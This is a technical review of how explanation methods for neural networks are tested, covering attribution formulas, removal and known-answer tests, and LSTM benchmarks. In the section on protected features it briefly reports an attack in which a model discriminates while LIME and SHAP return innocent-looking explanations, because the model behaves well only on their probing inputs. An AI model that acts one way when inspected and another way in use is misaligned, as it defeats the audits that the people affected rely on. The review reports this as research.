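# Testing explanation methods for neural networks across datasets, architectures and protected features

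## Explanation methods, how they are tested, and what can go wrong

An explanation method is a procedure for describing what led a trained model to a given output. Most of the work concerns neural networks, because a network's output depends on thousands to billions of internal numbers, and people cannot read the reasons for an output directly from them. A loan applicant may want to know which entries on the form led to a refusal. A developer may want to check that a classifier of skin photographs responds to the lesion and not to the ruler next to it. The most common explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) a score for its influence on one output.

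There are dozens of explanation methods, and they often disagree about the same output. It is hard to tell which is right because, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew which features mattered to the model would not need to estimate them. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. Some tests measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. Others measure plausibility, which is how well it matches what people think should matter. Researchers typically run these tests on a few datasets and one or two kinds of network, then report an average over everyone in the data. The results don't show whether the best method would also be best on other datasets and networks, or whether the explanations are as good for women as for men.

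### What a network computes

A trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns other numbers, such as the probability that a review is negative. It does this in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and passes them through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on many examples. If the input is text, software first splits it into words or pieces of words (tokens) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers.

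Networks differ in how their layers connect. A convolutional network, for years the standard design for images, slides small grids of weights across the picture. Each grid computes the same weighted sum at every position, so one grid may respond to vertical edges wherever they occur. The responses of each grid form a map. Later layers apply further grids to these maps, so they respond to larger, more complex patterns. The last layers turn the final maps into a score for each class.

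A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. For text, it computes a new vector at each word, called the state, from the previous state and the word's vector. A classifier then uses the final state. The influence of early words tends to fade over many steps. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the best-known recurrent design, counters this with a second vector, the memory cell, and with gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the cell to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on.

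A transformer processes the tokens in a text in parallel. In each layer, it computes attention weights for each token over the tokens that token can draw on, takes the weighted average of their vectors, and uses the result to update the token's own vector. After a dozen layers, each vector carries information from much of the text. Large language models are transformers, and so is BERT, an older and smaller model that many text studies use. A vision transformer does the same with an image, which it cuts into square patches and treats as tokens.

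### Computing an attribution

Four methods have short formulas. Here f(x) is the output under explanation, usually the score of one class, and xᵢ is feature number i.

| Method | Score for feature i |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced) |

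The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes very slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value. In text, each token is represented by a vector, so the token's score is usually the sum of the scores of the vector's entries.

Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of features, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change from the baseline. The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show why this matters with the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The curve has flattened out by that point, so the gradient is only 0.034 and the feature looks almost irrelevant, but integrated gradients with a baseline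 of 0 gives it a score of 0.993, which is the full rise in the output since x = 0.

The drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline. In another of the paper's examples, the model multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, and both equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives ½, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results are valid because each compares the input with a different baseline.

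Occlusion replaces a feature or an image patch with a neutral value and measures the drop in output, so it needs no gradient.

The other four methods that recur in the comparisons are easier to describe in words:

- LIME makes many altered copies of one input, with parts switched off at random, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.
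- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. It imagines the features arriving one by one, records how much the output changes when a given feature arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders. The number of feature subsets doubles with each extra feature, so practical versions mostly sample.
- Grad-CAM takes the maps from a late convolutional layer, weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap over the image.
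- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit's share goes to the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, and the total stays constant. There are several rules for the division, and they give different heatmaps.

Some explanation methods depend on the network's architecture. The original form of Grad-CAM requires convolutional feature maps, and relevance propagation needs a separate rule for an LSTM's gates or a transformer's attention.

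### Kinds of test

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that each proposed a way to score explanations automatically, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly try to measure whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, so there is no agreed way to measure this. Comparisons across datasets, networks and social groups rely mostly on five kinds of test.

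A removal test deletes or masks the features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest and measures how the output changes. For text the usual pair of scores comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top features alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a short film review a probability of 0.90 of being negative, and an explanation method ranks "dreadful" as the top word. Without that word the probability falls to 0.35. With that word alone it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good, because the removed word carried much of the model's confidence. Low sufficiency is good, because the word nearly reproduces the output by itself. (The name is unfortunate: a *low* sufficiency score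 means that the word suffices.)

How many words count as "top" is arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues also average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens, and they report the scores of a random ranking for comparison. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes the two measures as widely adopted, but versions differ. ERASER measures lost probability, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed predictions. The fall from 0.90 to 0.35 would count there because it changes the predicted class, but a fall to 0.55 would not.

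Dembinsky and colleagues warn that removal tests are also unreliable when the input contains redundant information. If the same review contained "awful" as well, deleting "dreadful" might lower the probability only to 0.88. "Dreadful" would then appear to hardly matter, even if the model uses both words.

A known-answer test avoids guesswork by using data or a model built so that the important features are known in advance. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text in which researchers plant a telltale word in the training data, verify that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether each explanation method ranks the word near the top. Verifying that the model relies on the word is easy to skip but necessary, because a network can solve a task in a way its designers did not intend. One concern about such tests is that planted words and artificial tasks are simpler than real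 ones.

Agreement with human annotation is easy to compute once people have marked the evidence, and all seven ERASER datasets include passages that annotators highlighted as support for the right answer. But agreement measures plausibility, and the more plausible of two methods can be the less faithful one. When DeYoung and colleagues tested attribution methods on ERASER's film reviews, a model's attention weights scored 0.417 for agreement with the human highlights, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while LIME scored 0.280 and random scores reached 0.259. On comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness, LIME scored higher than attention, at 0.187 against 0.129, with random scores at 0.058. There is no reason to expect a model to use the same evidence as a person. If it relies on an irrelevant detail, an explanation that correctly identifies that detail will agree less with the human highlights.

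Stability tests change the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. An explanation of a loan decision is not much use if it changes substantially when the applicant's income changes by one euro. However, stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) repeats a warning from earlier work that it is risky to assume a faithful method must give similar explanations for similar inputs. The network may treat two nearly identical inputs quite differently, and a faithful explanation should then differ too.

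Some explanations are themselves small models, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree, that imitate the large one. Surrogate fidelity is how closely the small model reproduces the large model's outputs. If the two give the same decision for 93 of 100 applicants, fidelity is 93 percent. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that the literature uses both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for how well an explanation captures the model's behaviour. The two terms should be kept separate because a surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching its reasons. For example, a surrogate that uses postcode can imitate a model that uses income if rich and poor applicants live in different places.

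### Unfamiliar inputs

The classifier in the review example learned from whole reviews. "The ending is" with the adjective missing, or the single word "dreadful", may be unlike anything in its training data, and training does little to constrain a network's output on such inputs. The drop to 0.35 might mean that the classifier relied on "dreadful", or that broken sentences happen to push this network towards "positive". *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) raises the same point about truncated sentences in language models that generate text.

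Hooker and colleagues showed how large the effect can be for images by replacing 90 percent of the pixels, chosen at random, with a constant colour. ResNet-50, a fifty-layer convolutional network, classified 76.68 percent of clean ImageNet test images correctly but only 0.5 percent of the altered ones. When the researchers trained networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, those networks reached 63.53 percent accuracy. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and most of the drop in accuracy came from the images looking unfamiliar to the original network.

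Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to remove the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, train new networks, and measure how far accuracy falls. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) object that the retrained network is a different model that can use other parts of the image, and that even the shape of the blanked-out region can reveal the class. On their view, retraining measures which pixels are informative in the data, while the explanation was about one particular model. This objection seems right, but Hooker and colleagues, who concede that the model changes, reply that if accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

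Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) offer a different diagnosis in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one fixed model, there is no ambiguity that replacing the features caused the drop. In their view, the problem is that people expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a BERT model is trained to label single words as positive or negative, and each prediction is explained by swapping the word for a placeholder token. The placeholder never occurred in the labelled training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Every explanation of this model compares the output for a real word with that largely arbitrary output.

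Their remedy is to include shortened copies of the examples in the original training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It also changed the explanation scores a great deal. For explanations found by random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset in their main comparison, by up to 24 points out of 100. The ranking of methods could change too. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a rule-finding method called Anchors had better (lower) sufficiency than LIME with ordinary models, 11.9 against 20.0, but LIME had the better score with the specially trained models, 27.1 against 31.0. Because these are different models, some of the shift may reflect a real change in how they use words.

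Known-answer tests give a cleaner check. *AttributionLab* (2023) controlled both the images and the network, so the correct attribution was known. The ranking of methods by removal scores agreed substantially less with the known-answer ranking when removed pixels were set to a value the network had not been trained on.

Some removal results are still useful. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes a family of attribution methods for language models, reran its whole removal benchmark with a padding token in place of zeros. On two of the three model families, LLaMA and Qwen, the new methods kept their ranking relative to the older ones. This suggests that the choice of filler didn't determine the ranking for those two families. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliar inputs didn't affect the ranking, since a text full of padding is no more natural than one full of zeros.

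### Comparing rankings

Whether a result carries over often comes down to whether two rankings agree, and the usual measure is Spearman rank correlation. Rank the same n items in two settings, take the difference d between each item's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

(The formula assumes no ties.) Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. Suppose five explanation methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on film reviews and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on news articles. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With only five methods, this is limited evidence of strong ranking transfer, the degree to which the order of methods found in one setting holds in another. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 agree with the first list at least this well, so chance alone would produce a ρ of 0.8 or higher about one time in fifteen. The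 ranked items can also be the features of a single input, in which case ρ measures how far two attributions agree about that input, not ranking transfer.

Chance is one reason why a study's result may not support the conclusion drawn from it. Methodologists of the social sciences call such a reason a threat to validity and commonly sort them into four kinds, which fit explanation studies well:

- Construct: the score measures something other than what its name suggests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of attention explanations on one dataset from 0.13 to 0.61, with a routine that detects shortened inputs and treats them differently, while the model's score on the actual task stayed at 58.2.
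- Internal: another factor caused the difference. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that ResNet-50 changes its predictions sooner than a vision transformer as random parts of an image disappear, so a removal test could score the same method differently on the two networks even if its explanations were equally faithful.
- Statistical: noise, or a large number of tests, produced the result. Seven methods compared in pairs on six datasets make 126 comparisons, and at the customary 5 percent threshold about six of them will look significant even if all the methods are equally good.
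- External: the result does not carry over to other data, models or people. Gevaert and colleagues scored attribution methods on eight image datasets and found that results on one did not necessarily hold on another.

One experiment can face several of these threats at once. For example, unfamiliar inputs threaten internal validity when they distort a comparison between two networks, and construct validity when the score mostly measures how a network reacts to damaged input.

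### Two questions about protected features

A protected feature is an attribute, such as sex, race or age, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Explanations relate to protected features in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One question is whether an explanation reveals that the model uses a protected feature. Hase and colleagues list this check among the purposes of attribution, since a user could confirm that a decision rested on acceptable features, or dispute it if it did not. If a model receives sex as an input column, a faithful attribution should give that column a high score. More often the column is absent and the model uses a proxy, a permitted feature from which the protected one can be partly inferred. The attribution can then credit only the proxy, such as a postcode or first name, and someone has to recognise what it stands for. A model can also be trained to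 hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey recount an attack in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data while LIME and SHAP returned innocent-looking explanations. The attack works because both methods query the model on altered inputs, and a model can learn to behave well on those inputs specifically.

Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose a surrogate imitates a lending model for 900 men and 100 women, and matches its decisions for 95 percent of the men and 75 percent of the women. Overall fidelity is 93 percent, which looks excellent, but the fidelity gap between men and women is 20 points. The fidelity gap is the difference in fidelity between groups, or between one group and the average. Here the surrogate contradicts the model's decision for one in four women, so a woman who asks why the bank refused her may get an explanation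 based on a surrogate that would have approved her.

The answers to these questions can differ. A model may make no use of sex and its explanations may still be worse for women, perhaps because the surrogate was trained on data from few women. Another model may penalise women while its explanations are equally faithful for both sexes, in which case they will show the penalty.

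## Recurrent networks for text tested on tasks with known answers

Recurrent networks are a hard case for explanation methods because of how they store information. At step t, an LSTM computes its memory cell c and its state h as

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

Here gₜ is the new information, or signal, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The forget gate fₜ, the input gate iₜ and the output gate oₜ depend on the current word and the previous state.

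When a gate multiplies a signal, there is no obvious way to divide credit for the result between them. A gate of 0.5 and a signal of 0.8 give 0.4, and setting either to zero would make the result zero. Distance is also a problem, because every later forget gate multiplies what a word wrote into the cell. With forget gates of 0.9, only 12 percent of it is left after 20 steps. The word may also have changed the later gates, in which case part of its influence is in how those gates changed other words' contributions.

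### Dividing credit at a gate

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a special rule for the product of a gate and a signal. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared several such rules in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. In the table, R is the relevance that arrives at the product, z_g is the value of the gate, and z_s is the value of the signal.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives |
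|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R |
| Proportional | R · z_g / (z_g + z_s) | R · z_s / (z_g + z_s) |
| Equal split | R / 2 | R / 2 |

The proportional rule works badly when the signal is negative. Suppose the gate is 0.9 and the signal is −0.8, so that their product is −0.72, and the relevance is also −0.72. The rule divides by their sum, 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the gate receives 9 × −0.72 = −6.48 and the signal receives −8 × −0.72 = +5.76. The two shares still add up to −0.72, but they are many times too large and the signal's share has the wrong sign. To keep the rule numerically stable on real sentences, Arras and colleagues had to use a stabilising constant of 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

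Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, defend signal-take-all on two grounds. One is that the designers of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information, not to carry it. The other is mathematical. To explain a value, one can compare it with the nearest point at which it would be zero. A gate's value never quite reaches zero, so the product is zero only where the signal is. The nearest such point has the same gate and no signal, and the whole difference then belongs to the signal. (With a tanh signal this holds only approximately.)

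The same chapter gives a counterexample in which an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The researchers trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves, then applied relevance propagation. Signal-take-all gave the moneybag no relevance, although there would have been no reward without it. The network had used the moneybag to open an input gate, and after that it counted coins. The proportional and equal-split rules both gave the moneybag some relevance. Signal-take-all therefore assumes that a network keeps the important information in its signals, which isn't true of all networks.

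### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed specifically for LSTMs, runs forwards. The user picks a word or phrase, and the method splits the state at every step into two parts,

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ,

where β holds what comes from the phrase alone and γ holds everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. At the end of the text, the output layer's weights turn the final β into the phrase's score.

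The method splits the output of a non-linear function by averaging each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs could be added, much as SHAP does. Suppose tanh receives 2 from the phrase and 1 from the rest. If the phrase comes first, it contributes tanh 2 = 0.96. If it comes last, it contributes tanh 3 − tanh 1 = 0.23. The average is 0.60, and the same calculation gives 0.40 for the rest. Once the gates and signals have been split into sums, the method multiplies them out. The product of the phrase's part of a gate and its part of a signal goes to β, and any term that mixes the phrase with other words goes to γ. β can therefore include the phrase's effect in opening a gate to its own signal, but not its effect in opening a gate to other words' signals, as the moneybag did.

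The method is attractive because it can score phrases. In "used to be my favorite", from a negative Yelp review, it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four older methods rated "favorite" neutral or negative. To check the scores for single words, Murdoch and colleagues compared them with the coefficients of a logistic regression that ignores word order. On film reviews the correlation was 0.76, against 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the others. Arras and colleagues object to this comparison because an LSTM can use order and context, so its true word scores may well differ from those of a model that can't. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, a 2020 paper that builds on the method, also points out that the decomposition is only an approximation, partly because someone has to decide how to share credit between a phrase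 and its interactions.

### Documents spliced from several sources

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) found a way to get approximate known answers for real text without annotators. They trained networks to sort posts from 20 discussion groups by topic (the 20 Newsgroups dataset) and to sort Yelp reviews into positive and negative. They trained five networks on each dataset: an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler gated design), a convolutional network, and "quasi-recurrent" versions of the LSTM and GRU, in which convolutions do most of the computation and a gated layer combines the results.

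They then split the test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. Each network classified the resulting hybrid documents. If a hybrid contains sentences about electronics, hockey and the Middle East, and the network classifies it as electronics, the evidence for that decision is most likely in the electronics sentences. An explanation method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest comes from a document of the predicted class, so "voltage" from an electronics post would count but "goalie" from a hockey post would not. The researchers discarded hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the source documents' classes. These made up under 0.1 percent of hybrids for Yelp but 14 to 20 percent for 20 Newsgroups.

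One reason to avoid human highlights is that annotators may miss words a network uses. For example, the surname Kolstad occurs 13 times in 20 Newsgroups, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a network could easily learn to associate it with electronics. Relevance propagation marked the name as evidence in one post, but the human annotator did not.

The table gives the share of hits for the LSTM and the convolutional network. The last column gives the LSTM's results on the agreement task, described below. LIMSSE is the researchers' variant of LIME, which uses 3,000 random snippets of up to six words as its altered copies.

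| Method | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, conv. | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, conv. | Agreement, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | .25 | .79 | .67 | .68 | .63 |
| Gradient times input | .59 | .89 | .81 | .86 | .73 |
| Integrated gradients | .60 | .89 | .85 | .87 | .78 |
| Occlusion, one word | .60 | .82 | .74 | .61 | .86 |
| Relevance propagation | .79 | .89 | .91 | .86 | .86 |
| LIMSSE | .83 | .89 | .93 | .91 | .67 |
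| Random word | .22 | .21 | .70 | .66 | .27 |

Such scores can be misleading on their own, as the top row shows. The gradient norm scores a word by the length of its gradient vector, ignoring direction. Its results differ greatly between architectures on 20 Newsgroups, at .25 for the LSTM and .79 for the convolutional network, but barely differ on Yelp, at .67 and .68. Both Yelp results are at chance, since a randomly chosen word scores .70 and .66 there. With only two classes, most of a hybrid's words tend to come from reviews of the predicted class. The method worked only for the convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, so even for a single architecture the result didn't carry over from one dataset to the other.

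Architecture also changes how much the choice of method matters. On 20 Newsgroups, the six methods' scores range from .79 to .89 for the convolutional network and from .25 to .83 for the LSTM. This is partly because relevance propagation is almost the same calculation as gradient times input for convolutional networks of this type, and the two scored identically on both datasets. The calculations differ when a network has gates and tanh functions. Poerner and colleagues used the signal-take-all rule throughout, so their good results for relevance propagation on recurrent networks apply specifically to that rule.

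### Subject-verb agreement

A reader can judge a review from a few phrases, but some tasks depend on distant words. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because it agrees with "children", not with the nearer noun "telescope". Poerner and colleagues trained four recurrent networks to read a Wikipedia sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. When a network predicted correctly, an explanation method scored a hit if it ranked the subject highest. They tested this on about 1.4 million sentences.

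Relevance propagation scored between .86 and .91 on all four networks. LIMSSE, the best method on hybrid documents, scored .62 to .67, which is no better than always choosing the last word before the verb (.66 to .67). The researchers had expected this, because a method that processes six words at a time can't detect a longer dependency. In one example, it highlighted every singular noun. The gradient norm scored .63 on the LSTM and .19 on the quasi-recurrent LSTM, though on 20 Newsgroups it had done slightly better on the quasi-recurrent LSTM than on the LSTM.

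Explanations can also be tested on the network's wrong predictions. If the network predicts a plural verb where the sentence needs a singular one, a good explanation should point to a plural noun that caused the error. Relevance propagation did so in 52 to 63 percent of such cases, compared with about 12 percent for a randomly chosen word.

The weak point is the assumption that the network relies on the subject. Poerner and colleagues themselves give an exception, "few if any events in history are", where "few" is a good clue to the plural. They argue that such cases make the absolute scores unreliable but not the comparisons between methods. That is true if the exceptions lower every method's score equally, but it is less convincing if a faithful method loses points for finding "few" while a method biased towards nouns gains them.

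In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) applied relevance propagation to an LSTM language model, which predicts the next word and has no special training in subject-verb agreement. The subject received the largest relevance score in only 16 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the sentence's grammatical template. For sentences such as "The farmers smile and swim", the model chose the right form of the second verb 99 percent of the time, but the subject received the largest score in only 25 percent of cases. Much of the relevance went to the first verb and to "and". Relying on these words is sensible, since "smile" already shows that the subject is plural.

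The scores are harder to justify in the simplest template, where the model sees just two words, such as "The senators", and always got the verb right. "The" is the same in singular and plural, but it still received the larger score about a third of the time. The model may use "The" to adjust the weight of the noun, as Hao suggests, or relevance propagation may assign the scores incorrectly. The agreement test can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how the model works.

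### Adding and subtracting

A much simpler task removes most of this doubt. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single memory cell and 17 adjustable weights to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Each step has two slots. In most steps, one slot holds a random number that the network must ignore. The two numbers it must use are in the other slot. For each task, the researchers kept 50 networks that had learned it almost perfectly, then explained their outputs on 2,500 new sequences.

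Suppose a network must add the numbers marked with asterisks in the sequence 0.7, 0.6\*, −0.9, −0.8\*, 0.5. The answer is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A correct attribution assigns 0.6 and −0.8 to the marked numbers and zero to everything else. Occlusion produces these scores if the network still adds correctly when a number is missing. Setting the 0.6 to zero changes the output from −0.2 to −0.8, so its score is −0.2 − (−0.8) = 0.6.

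For subtraction, suppose the input is 0.7, 0.9\*, 0.8, 0.6\*, 0.5. The answer is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the correct scores are 0.9 and −0.6. Subtraction is harder for the network because it has to treat the second marked number differently from the first. It can also be harder for occlusion, because removing the 0.6 leaves only one marked number, and the training inputs always had exactly two. If the network then returned 0.5 instead of 0.9, the score for the 0.6 would be 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 instead of −0.6.

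The same example shows why the gate rule matters. Suppose the network stores 0.9 in its cell, keeps it there with forget gates of 1, and finally adds −0.6. Relevance propagation starts with the output, 0.3, and divides it in proportion to the terms, so 0.9 goes to the old cell and −0.6 to the new number. The 0.9 then passes back through the forget gates. Signal-take-all delivers all of it to the first marked number. Under the equal split, each gate diverts half to whatever set that gate, so after five gates only 0.9/32 ≈ 0.03 is left on the direct path.

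The table gives the average correlation between each method's scores and the two true numbers. A perfect method would have correlations of 1 and 1 on addition, and 1 and −1 on subtraction. The next column gives the share of total absolute relevance that fell on the two marked numbers in subtraction. The last column is for the word-deletion test that follows.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Share on marked numbers | Word deletion |
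|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% | 66 |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.26, −0.50 | 49% | 92 |
| Relevance propagation, signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% | 97 |
| Relevance propagation, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% | 15 |
| Relevance propagation, equal split | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.08, −0.29 | 42% | −3 |

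Four methods recovered the numbers on addition, but only gradient times input and signal-take-all still did so on subtraction. Arras and colleagues attribute occlusion's failure to the unfamiliar input. They suspect that contextual decomposition failed because the gates were saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that the method's linear approximation breaks down. Results for contextual decomposition also varied widely between networks.

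They then tested real sentences, using an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive and is correct only 46.3 percent of the time. They deleted up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the loss of accuracy. On their scale, deleting random words scores 0, and deleting the words ranked highest by a version of occlusion that measures the change in the predicted probability scores 100. That version has an advantage because it ranks words by almost the same operation as the test. The version of occlusion in the table, which measures the change in the raw class score, scored 96.

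Contextual decomposition and occlusion do well here, although they failed the subtraction task. Gradient times input passed that task but reaches only 66 here. Signal-take-all is near the top on both tests. The order was similar for misclassified sentences. When the researchers deleted the lowest-ranked words, which should be evidence against the correct class, signal-take-all recovered 49 percent as much accuracy as the reference method, compared with 36 percent for contextual decomposition and 31 percent for gradient times input.

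### Networks with hand-set weights

Even a one-cell network has learned its own solution, and the researchers infer from its outputs that it subtracts. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, instead set the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so every step of the computation is known. All four solve their tasks perfectly. Hao tested the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and relevance propagation with the signal-take-all rule.

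The simplest network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its gates are all fixed at almost exactly 1, and its cell value rises by 0.46 for each a and falls by 0.46 for each b. The letters' scores should therefore be about equal in size, with opposite signs for a and b. Gradient times input and integrated gradients produced this pattern, but relevance propagation assigned the whole score for "aabbb" to the last b. This method distributes relevance backward in proportion to the cell's value, which is zero after "aabb", so the first four letters receive no relevance.

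Hao confirmed this by loosening the gates so that the count no longer returned exactly to zero. With gates of 0.982, only 0.2 percent of balanced openings received a blank explanation, but the network's accuracy fell to 90.1 percent. With gates closer to 1, accuracy was perfect and the share of blanks rose from 22 percent to nearly 100 percent.

Two other networks perform the same task of detecting whether a string contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but not necessarily side by side. The "counter" network counts letters and uses those counts to open the gates of further counters for completed pairs. The "automaton" network stores only its current state and the latest letter, and overwrites both at every step. For "acb", an explanation of either network should credit the a and the b. On the counter network, relevance propagation credited only the b and missed the a, which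 had acted by opening a gate, as the moneybag did. On the automaton network, the gradient, gradient times input and relevance propagation all credited only the last letter, whatever came before it.

Hao measured this with a removal test, repeatedly deleting the top-ranked letter until no pair was left and recording how much of the string had been deleted. Lower scores are better. Any string of these letters is a valid input, so the usual concern about unfamiliar inputs does not apply.

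| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients scored close to the best possible result on one LSTM and close to random on the other, even though the two networks give the same answer for every string. A ranking of methods can therefore differ between networks with the same architecture, task and accuracy because they compute the answer differently.

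The fourth network predicts the next closing bracket in a string such as "[(". The three gradient-based methods returned only zeros for this network because its saturated functions have no slope. Only relevance propagation reliably found the matching bracket. No method gave the expected answer on all four networks.

### From toy tasks to ordinary text

The main objection to these tests is that nobody needs explanations for strings of a's and b's. Hao's networks have far more extreme weights than training would normally produce, and blank explanations became rare when the gates were looser. A one-cell LSTM can store a number only in its one cell, which suits the signal-take-all rule. In their chapter, Arras and colleagues report that the rule's results get worse when the arithmetic networks have more cells, perhaps because the gates then store some of the values. Hybrid documents use real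 sentences, but the sentences don't follow a connected line of thought. A positive review also usually contains some neutral or negative sentences, so a top word from the "right" source may not be evidence.

Arras and colleagues describe their arithmetic test as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that a method that passes may still fail on language, but one that fails is not trustworthy in a more complex setting. The first claim is clearly right, but the second goes a little too far, since contextual decomposition failed subtraction yet came close to the best methods on film reviews. Its approximation may fail in a one-cell network but work in a larger one.

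These tests can refute a general claim, such as that a method finds the inputs that matter in any LSTM, because one wrong explanation of a small network with a known mechanism is enough to disprove it. They also show why a method failed, for example because a gate carries information or a cell returns to zero, and a developer can look for the same causes in a larger model. A low score on ordinary text rarely shows why the method failed. The toy results are much weaker evidence for choosing between methods for a particular application.

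Later work applied the agreement test to transformers. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applied it and other grammatical tests to several language models, and found that a method that splits the output score into contributions from each token matched the linguistic evidence better than gradient and erasure methods. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a version from natural sentences for BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, because existing benchmarks often relied on short artificial templates. Natural sentences answer part of the objection, but using the test still requires assuming that the model relies on the subject.

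The rules for gates have also been applied to newer architectures, where their ranking has changed. A transformer multiplies attention weights by the vectors of other tokens, so relevance must again be divided between two factors. One version of relevance propagation treats the attention weights as constants, which is equivalent to the signal-take-all rule. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally, and Arras and colleagues note that it performed better than the older version in its developers' evaluation. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) also found that an equal split worked better than treating one factor as constant at the output gate of Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network.

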